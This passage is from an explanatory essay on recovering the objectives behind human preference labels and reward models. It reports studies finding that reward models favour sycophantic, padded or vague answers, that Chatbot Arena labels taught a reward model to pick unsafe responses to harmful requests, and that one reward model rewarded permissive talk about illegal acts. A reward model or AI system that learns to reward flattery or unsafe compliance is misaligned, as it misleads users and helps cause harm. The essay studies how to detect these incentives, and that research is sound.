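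The features therefore have some connection with the reasons people give, but the comparison probably makes it look closer than it is. Active features describe visible differences between the two responses, and a rater's explanation will also mention a visible difference, so the two should match more often than chance even when the feature had no effect on the choice. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so their explanations can't establish whether a feature affected the choice.

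An average can also hide opposite preferences. Community Alignment identifies its raters by number, so the researchers could estimate how each feature's effect varied from person to person. The effect of using paragraphs instead of bullet points varied most. Raters disliked paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred them. "Select the response with bullet points" would explain those raters' choices poorly, even if it scored well on the whole dataset.

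### Edited responses

Regression compares responses that happened to differ, whereas in an experiment researchers can deliberately change one attribute and see whether the choices change. To find out whether the rater in the basil example rejected the list of eight tips because of a mistake in it, an editor could correct the mistake and leave everything else alone. Each new rater would then compare the short answer with either the original list or the corrected one, chosen at random.

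If 70% of raters choose the short answer over the original list and only 50% choose it over the corrected one, the mistake accounts for 20 percentage points. With 200 raters in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about ±9 points. If both groups choose the short answer 70% of the time, the mistake had little effect and brevity remains a plausible explanation. Shortening the list in a second edit could test brevity directly.

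In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of responses edited so that one had more of a chosen feature: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of cases, and their choices often differed from people's. A rule that describes a reward model's choices may therefore not describe the choices of the people whose labels trained it. Testing raters' reasons requires human labels on the edited pairs, because a language model's choices would only show what the model responds to.

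The main difficulty is changing only one attribute of an answer. An editor who makes an answer longer has to add content, which may be useful, repetitive or wrong. A language model that rewrites an answer to be friendlier may also make it smoother. One precaution is to have the same editor also rewrite the answer without changing the attribute, then compare the two rewrites, so that both contain any general effects of rewriting. The size of the edit also matters, because raters may like an extra 20 words but dislike an extra 300.

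Even a perfect edit identifies only a cause of the rater's choice, which may not be a reason the rater would recognise. Someone might choose padded answers more often than short ones while sincerely believing they were choosing the more thorough answer. The experiment would show that length affected the choice, but not that the person was following the rule "select the longer response". The result is also an average over the raters, so it can't show why a particular rater chose a particular answer.

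### Changing the labels and retraining

A developer may care more about how labels will affect a model than about the raters who gave them. The most direct test is to change some labels and retrain the model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* includes such an experiment on the Arena data, where voters disliked refusals. The researchers found that the refusal feature was strongest in comparisons where one response rightly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. In these comparisons, voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

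They flipped the labels on up to 1,000 comparisons, choosing those where the feature was strongest, and trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the result. They then tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. With the original labels, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so it was systematically choosing unsafe answers. With 1,000 flipped labels, it scored 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error.

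The paper's abstract reports this as a 37% safety gain, which means 37 percentage points. Accuracy rose to about five times its original level but was still below 50%. The test covered a small reward model, not a chatbot trained with one.

The experiment shows that changing these labels changes what a reward model learns, which correlation alone can't establish. It is less clear how much harm the original labels did, because flipping a label removes an example of an unsafe preference and adds an example of a safe one, and either change could have produced the improvement. Deleting the same 1,000 comparisons would measure the first effect separately. Flipping 1,000 labels at random would show whether the choice of comparisons mattered, although the size of the gain strongly suggests that it did.

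None of this shows why people voted as they did. The same labels could have come from voters who enjoyed harmful content, voters who were testing whether a chatbot would break its rules, or voters who disliked being refused. The reward model would learn the same thing from each group, and flipping the labels would have the same effect. The method is therefore best suited to testing whether an objective in the data has consequences regardless of anyone's intentions, which is the question Findeis and colleagues raise.

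The labels also affect leaderboards. When the researchers recalculated the Arena ranking with flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Elo, the ranking's rating scale. Claude-3.5-Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini-1.5-Pro. The original ranking did not show how much of the gap between these two models came from voters' dislike of refusals.

### The same question about reward models

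Researchers also look for the objectives inside a reward model, where there are no human motives to recover. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces a method called Obj-Disco. It uses copies of a language model saved at successive points in training to try to explain the reward that guided the training as a combination of a few plain-language objectives.

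The method adds one objective at a time. A program first finds prompts for which the current list predicts the reward badly. A language model sees how the trained model's answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes objectives to describe the trend. The program selects the one that reduces the prediction error most, then makes two further checks. Several language models must give responses similar scores when they use the objective's written description, and the average score on the objective must follow a simple curve over the course of training. The error is

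$$\text{Obj-Error} = \sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R-C(r_1,\dots,r_k)\right)^2\right]}$$

where $R$ is the reward for a response, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are its scores on the objectives, and $C$ is a fitted function, such as a weighted sum, that combines them. The average covers responses from all $T$ saved copies of the model.

Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco consistently captures more than 90% of the reward behaviour of popular open-source reward models. This figure measures something different from the roughly 65% that constitutions achieve on human labels. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, so a good enough explanation could in principle reach 100%, whereas no single objective can match all the choices of human raters, because they disagree. Obj-Disco's list of objectives also benefits from a fitted function, which uses the scores it has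 to predict to learn how much weight each objective should get.

Obj-Error measures how close the predicted scores are to the real ones, while accuracy on labels measures how often the method picks the right response out of two. If 90% meant that the predictions explained 90% of the variance in reward, they would still pick the higher-reward response only about three-quarters of the time when two rewards differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Including responses from both early and late in training probably makes the scores easier to predict, because the scores vary more.

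A good explanation of a reward model can be a poor explanation of the human labels it was trained on. Suppose a reward model matches 75% of the labels and a list of objectives reproduces 90% of the reward model's choices. The list could match anywhere from 65% of the labels, if it disagrees with the model only where the model is right, to 85%, if it disagrees only where the model is wrong. If the disagreements are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the list matches 70%.

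Correlated objectives are a problem here too. If answers become longer and more detailed during training, length and detail will both rise smoothly, and an objective based on either may reduce the error. Chen and colleagues address this partly with studies in which people assessed the results. They report that the objectives from Obj-Disco were significantly more causal to the trained model's final behaviour than those from competing methods. This claim concerns what drove the model's behaviour, and would not show that the people whose preferences trained the reward model had the same objectives in mind.

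Chen and colleagues also used the method to look for harmful incentives. In a case study of safety training with an open-source reward model, the method consistently found that the reward encouraged the model to discuss illegal acts more permissively, which competing methods rarely detected. A developer can act on that finding without knowing how the incentive got into the reward model, but would need to examine the labels to prevent it next time.

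## What a low score shows

An objective fails the test when the annotator's votes match only about half of the labels, as random guesses would, or far fewer. A score far below half, such as 30%, means that raters usually chose the response the objective would reject. A score near 50% is harder to interpret because it has at least six possible causes, and only one of them is that raters didn't care about the objective.

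### Scores well below 50%

Reversing every vote turns an accuracy of 30% into 70%, so a score far below chance is as informative as one equally far above. In *Feedback Forensics*, objectives that score below chance have a negative strength. Findeis and colleagues list the five traits that Chatbot Arena voters most discouraged. The last column converts strength to overall accuracy as before.

| Trait | Strength | 95% interval | Overall accuracy |
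| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.11 to −0.08 | 45.5% |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.08 to −0.06 | 46.5% |
| Acknowledges its own limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.04 | 47.5% |
| Refuses to answer the question | −0.05 | −0.05 to −0.04 | 47.5% |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 48.5% |

None of the intervals includes zero, even though the overall accuracies look like chance results. Some accuracies are close to 50% only because the trait rarely applies. For example, voters strongly disliked refusals in the few comparisons where the responses differed on that trait, but the overall accuracy for refusals was still 47.5%.

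The bias study in *Inverse Constitutional AI* supports part of this list. Findeis and colleagues used another annotator and a different sample of Arena votes, and they also found that voters rejected responses that acknowledged limits in the available information.

The original algorithm throws such results away because it discards any objective that makes reconstruction worse, however consistently. One candidate, "Select the response that is overly general and vague", applied to 23.1% of PRISM comparisons and matched only 26.1% of the labels there. That is about 450 correct votes and 1,280 incorrect ones, a deficit of about 830. A rule against vagueness would probably rank above the numbered-list objective, which had a surplus of about 570 on the same data. The rule would need its own test, though, because an annotator may not treat "more specific" as the exact reverse of "vague".

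The annotator can also cause a below-chance score, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on AlpacaEval's flipped labels. Another annotator might overlook the "not" in a negative objective and vote for the response it should reject. Reading about twenty of its votes should be enough to notice this.

### Neutrality in PRISM and Chatbot Arena

The same objective can score above chance on one dataset and below it on another, as "Select the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information" did in the bias study. The vote counts and intervals below follow from the published figures.

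| Dataset | Relevance | Votes | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 46.2% | about 3,460 | 58.0% | 56% to 60% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.2% | about 520 | 40.8% | 37% to 45% |
| AlpacaEval | 2.2% | about 14 | 50.0% | 23% to 77% |

PRISM raters tended to choose the more neutral response, and Arena voters tended to reject it. AlpacaEval's 50% comes from only 14 votes, too few to rule out a preference in either direction. Pooling equal numbers of votes from PRISM and Arena would have given an accuracy of 49.4% and hidden both preferences.

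PRISM's raters were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects, which probably explains why neutrality applied so often and why they valued it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that, in the same dataset and at equal length, a neutral tone that avoided partisan language raised a response's win rate by 9 points, while asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8. But declining to express any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. The neutrality objective combines balance, which these raters liked, with a lack of information, which they probably didn't. Its 58% may be an average of these two opposite effects, so separate objectives for balance and missing information would be more useful.

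### Objectives that raters ignored

The simplest explanation for a score near 50% is that the objective had nothing to do with the choices. For example, few raters would care which response's first word comes earlier in the alphabet, so an objective that favors that response should match about half the labels.

A failed significance test isn't enough to support this explanation. If an objective matches half of 65 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 62%, so the objective might be as good as most of those in published constitutions. It is better to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then collect enough votes to exclude anything larger. Showing that accuracy lies between 47% and 53% takes about 1,070 votes and a result very close to 50%. Narrowing the range to 48–52% takes about 2,400 votes.

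Even a precise 50% is only an average, though, and the other causes can produce it too.

### Responses that barely differ

If the annotator votes on pairs that barely differ on the objective, those votes can pull accuracy close to 50% even when raters have a strong preference.

Suppose the annotator votes for the more polite response in 1,000 comparisons. In 100 of them, one response is clearly more polite, and raters choose it 80% of the time. In the other 900, the difference is too small to notice, and the annotator's votes match half the labels. The total is 80 + 450 = 530 matches, or 53%. Testing only the 100 clear cases would give a score of 80%, with a margin of error of about ±8 points.

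Researchers can check how much the responses in each pair differ on the objective by reading a sample of comparisons, or by using a program if it can measure the difference, as it can with length. Neither method requires labels. *What's In My Human Feedback?* compares PRISM with Community Alignment, whose raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model and differed more in subject matter. An objective about refusals could therefore do well on PRISM and seem irrelevant on Community Alignment, even if the raters had the same preferences. To test it fairly on Community Alignment's raters, researchers would need new pairs in which only one response refuses.

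### Annotator errors

Let $a$ be the share of labels that the objective would match if the annotator always applied it correctly, and $q$ the share of votes in which the annotator does apply it correctly. A vote matches the label if the annotator is right and the correct vote would match, or if the annotator is wrong and the correct vote would not. If the annotator's errors are unrelated to whether the correct vote matches the label,

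$$\text{observed accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With both at 0.8, the observed accuracy is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An objective that deserved 80% gets 68%. The effect is easier to see after a rearrangement:

$$2 \times \text{observed accuracy} - 1 = (2a-1)(2q-1)$$

The annotator's errors multiply the score's distance from 50% by $2q-1$. At a $q$ of 0.8, the objective's lead over chance falls to 60% of its original size, and at 0.6 it falls to 20%. If $q$ is 0.5, every objective scores 50%, however well it describes the raters. If $q$ is below 0.5, an objective that describes the raters well scores below chance.

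Solving for $a$ gives a rough correction. The human study in *Feedback Forensics* estimates $q$ for four of the traits that Arena voters most encouraged, using single votes from the same annotator, Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Trait | Annotator's agreement with people ($q$) | Observed accuracy | Corrected accuracy ($a$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More verbose | 95% | 58% | 59% |
| More structured formatting | 89% | 62% | 65% |
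| More confident statements | 84% | 62% | 68% |
| More factually correct | 64% | 68% | 114% |

The correction hardly changes verbosity's score, but it moves confidence from a tie with formatting to slightly ahead of it. For factual correctness, the correction gives an impossible result. If the annotator were right only 64% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the labels, even an objective that described the raters perfectly could score at most 64%.

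At least one assumption must therefore be wrong. The 64% comes from a study of only 101 comparisons, many of which didn't count towards it, so the true figure could be much higher. Or the annotator's errors may correlate with the voters' preferences. If the annotator mistakes long, well-formatted answers for correct ones, and voters like such answers, its errors will raise the score, and the 68% will overstate how much voters cared about correctness.

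The formula can also overstate how much annotator errors lower the score. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes when the responses barely differ, where raters are close to indifferent. Suppose half the comparisons are clear, with an $a$ of 90% and no annotator errors, and the other half are unclear, with an $a$ of 50% and a $q$ of 60%. The average $a$ is 70% and the average $q$ is 80%, so the formula predicts a score of 62%. The actual score is 70%, because annotator errors don't lower the score on comparisons where $a$ is 50%.

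A researcher can estimate $q$ by labelling some comparisons by hand without seeing the votes. With 50 comparisons and a $q$ of 80%, the margin of error is about ±11 points, which is small enough to tell a competent annotator from one that guesses. Checking against a second model takes less work. Findeis and colleagues also recommend inspecting annotations by hand, especially for traits related to values, where the correct vote may be unclear.

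### Noisy labels

Raters also make mistakes, such as skimming a response, misreading the question or clicking the wrong button. If these mistakes are random, they shrink the lead over chance in the same way as the annotator's errors, and the two effects multiply. Suppose raters prefer the response favoured by the objective in 80% of comparisons, their recorded choice matches their preference 80% of the time, and the annotator is right 80% of the time. Each 80% rate gives a lead of 0.6 (80% minus 20%), so the combined lead is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, which gives an accuracy of 61%.

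Random lapses can't push a good objective below 50% unless they affect more than half the labels. They also weaken all objectives on a dataset by the same factor, so one can compare the score with those of other objectives. A score of 53% is fairly respectable if the best of forty objectives reaches 58%, but noise is a poor explanation for it if others reach 75% on the same comparisons. When several people have labelled each comparison, their rate of agreement also gives a ceiling for the score.

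### Raters with opposite preferences

If half the raters choose the more concise response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, concision matches 50% of the labels. Concision matters to all the raters, but the two groups' opposite preferences cancel out in the average.

Separate accuracy scores for each rater would distinguish two opposed groups from raters who are all indifferent. If everyone were indifferent and each person had labelled 100 comparisons, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone. With two opposed groups, it would be about 30. Without a record of who gave each label, the groups would be very hard to detect, because two raters chosen at random would agree on half the comparisons, the same as if both flipped coins.

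Findeis and colleagues looked for such differences by writing separate constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users with contrasting preferences. They generated three rules for each user. The table converts the published averages over six runs into numbers of correct choices.

| Labels | No constitution | User A's constitution | User B's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User A (12 comparisons) | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
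| User B (9 comparisons) | 8.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 |

Each constitution did best on the labels of the user it came from, but every difference amounts to fewer than two comparisons. There was also too little data to set any aside for testing. Findeis and colleagues consider this acceptable because they wanted to explain these labels, not predict new ones. But each constitution had an advantage on the labels the model had seen when writing it, so two users with identical preferences could produce the same pattern.

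The experiment with two groups of PRISM raters has the same weakness, but it shows how pooling groups can hide a difference between them. Group A's constitution matched 77.2% of that group's 30 labels and 37.9% of Group B's 80. It would have matched 48.6% of all 110 labels, and a researcher who saw only that figure might have rejected the constitution.

Overfitting can explain why the constitution did better on Group A's labels, but it doesn't easily explain a score as low as 37.9% on Group B's. Rules that fitted Group A only by chance should match about half of Group B's labels, or leave GPT-4o near its default score of 57%. The preferred responses in the two sets of comparisons therefore seem to have different qualities. It's less clear that the two groups of people have different tastes, because all of Group A's labels favour Mistral-7b. A useful control would be a constitution based on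 the labels of people outside Group A who also preferred Mistral-7b. If it had the same rules, they would describe the appeal of that chatbot rather than a regional taste.

Findeis and colleagues also warn that someone could misuse explanations of demographic groups by picking whichever one supports a prejudice.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* tests the Community Alignment raters' differences over paragraphs and bulleted lists on new comparisons. The researchers estimated the average effect of this feature from the half of raters who had labelled the least. For each of the other raters, they adjusted the estimate using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations, then predicted the person's remaining choices. With 16 conversations, AUC rose by up to 1.1%. The improvement is small, but the researchers adjusted only one feature. Because the test used choices that had played no part in the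 adjustment, some of the difference between raters must be real.

### Objectives that depend on context or on other objectives

The same rater may want a short answer to a simple question and a long answer to a difficult one. Suppose 30% of the prompts are simple, and concision matches the labels on 75% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its accuracy over the whole dataset is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 40%, or 50.5%.

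Scoring each type of prompt separately would show both preferences. The Arena data in *Feedback Forensics* has automatic topic labels that a researcher could use for this. But anyone who divides a dataset in enough ways will find a subset with a high score, so the researcher would need to confirm the result on new comparisons. If it holds, the researcher can add the condition to the objective, as in "select the more concise response if the question is simple".

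An objective that raters care about can also score low because it conflicts with another objective. For example, suppose raters like concision but care more about detail. If the shorter response often leaves something out, they will often prefer the longer one.

| The more concise response is | Comparisons | Labels matched by "more concise" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| less detailed | 600 | 240 (40%) |
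| equally detailed | 400 | 260 (65%) |
| All comparisons | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

A researcher who tested only concision would wrongly conclude that raters ignored it. Comparing responses with equal detail, or including both concision and detail in a regression, would show that raters preferred brevity when no detail was lost. High scores can mislead in the opposite way, when an objective gets credit for a trait that accompanies it.

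An objective can score low because raters use it only to break ties. They might choose the correct answer whenever only one is correct, and the friendlier answer otherwise. If 20% of comparisons are ties on correctness, and friendliness matches 80% of the labels on those ties and 50% on the rest, it scores 56% overall. It would do much better in an executor that checks correctness first and uses friendliness only for ties. Clifford and colleagues similarly note that an objective may work only under a particular rule for combining it with others.

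### When a search finds nothing harmful

Findeis and colleagues warn against concluding that a dataset's labels contain no preference about, say, demeaning women just because an automatic search found no such objective. Their own constitutions showed no direct evidence of bias related to gender or minorities, but they think this is probably because the datasets were small and the focus was on broadly applicable rules. They also note that a subtle social bias may coincide with a more innocent explanation for the same choices.

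The method can miss a harmful preference at several stages. If the preference affects 2% of comparisons and the search uses 65 of them, there is a 27% chance that the sample contains no affected comparison. If the model that proposes objectives detects the preference in only one affected comparison out of five, the chance that it never proposes the right objective is about 77%. With 648 comparisons, that chance falls to about 7%, but the 10% relevance limit would still remove the objective. Clustering can also remove it, because the program keeps only one rule from each group.

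In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, researchers ran the Inverse Constitutional AI method, using its authors' code, on five datasets and examined the top ten objectives for each. None of the ten for Chatbot Arena indicated that voters preferred unsafe responses, although the researchers' own method found this was among the strongest patterns in the data. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the Arena voters' preference for formatting and the Community Alignment raters' dislike of luxury recommendations.

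Across the five datasets, 28 of the older method's 50 objectives significantly predicted the labels after controlling for length and for each other, compared with 43 of 50 from the newer method. This comparison comes from the newer method's own evaluation, so it may somewhat favour that method. But when the researchers put both sets of objectives into one regression, 21 of the older method's remained significant, so each method had found something the other missed.

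The automatic search missed formatting, but when Findeis and colleagues tested a hand-made list of traits in *Feedback Forensics*, structured formatting was the most encouraged trait in the Arena data. An annotator can evidently detect this preference when given the objective, so the search must have either failed to propose it or ranked other objectives higher. Anyone worried about a specific harm should therefore write the objective directly and test it on as many relevant comparisons as possible.

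A researcher could also measure how often the search misses a bias by planting a known one, changing the labels in 2% of comparisons, and then running the search several times. If the search finds the planted bias in nine runs out of ten, failing to find a similar bias in the original data is meaningful evidence that there isn't one, but it is very weak evidence if the search finds the planted bias in only two.

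### Checks before rejecting an objective

We check whether the annotator applies the objective correctly before looking for differences between raters or types of prompt, because an annotator that misapplies the objective will also hide those differences. This order also puts the easier checks first.

1. Count the votes and calculate the interval around the accuracy. If it is wide, collect more votes before deciding anything. If it lies entirely below 50%, check for backwards votes, then test the reversed objective on new comparisons.
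2. Read some of the comparisons, including those marked "not applicable". If the responses barely differ on the objective, find or write pairs that do.
3. Label about 50 comparisons by hand and compare them with the annotator's votes. If the annotator does little better than guessing, reword the objective or change the model, then start again.
4. Look at how well other objectives do on the same labels, and at how often raters agree. If nothing predicts the labels, the dataset can't settle the matter.
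5. Score the raters separately, or in groups chosen beforehand.
6. Score different types of prompt separately, and control for traits that tend to accompany the objective or its opposite.
7. Test anything that turns up in steps 5 and 6 on new comparisons.

If accuracy is still close to 50%, with a narrow confidence interval, and is similar across groups and contexts, the researcher can reject the objective as an explanation of these raters' preferences on this kind of prompt.
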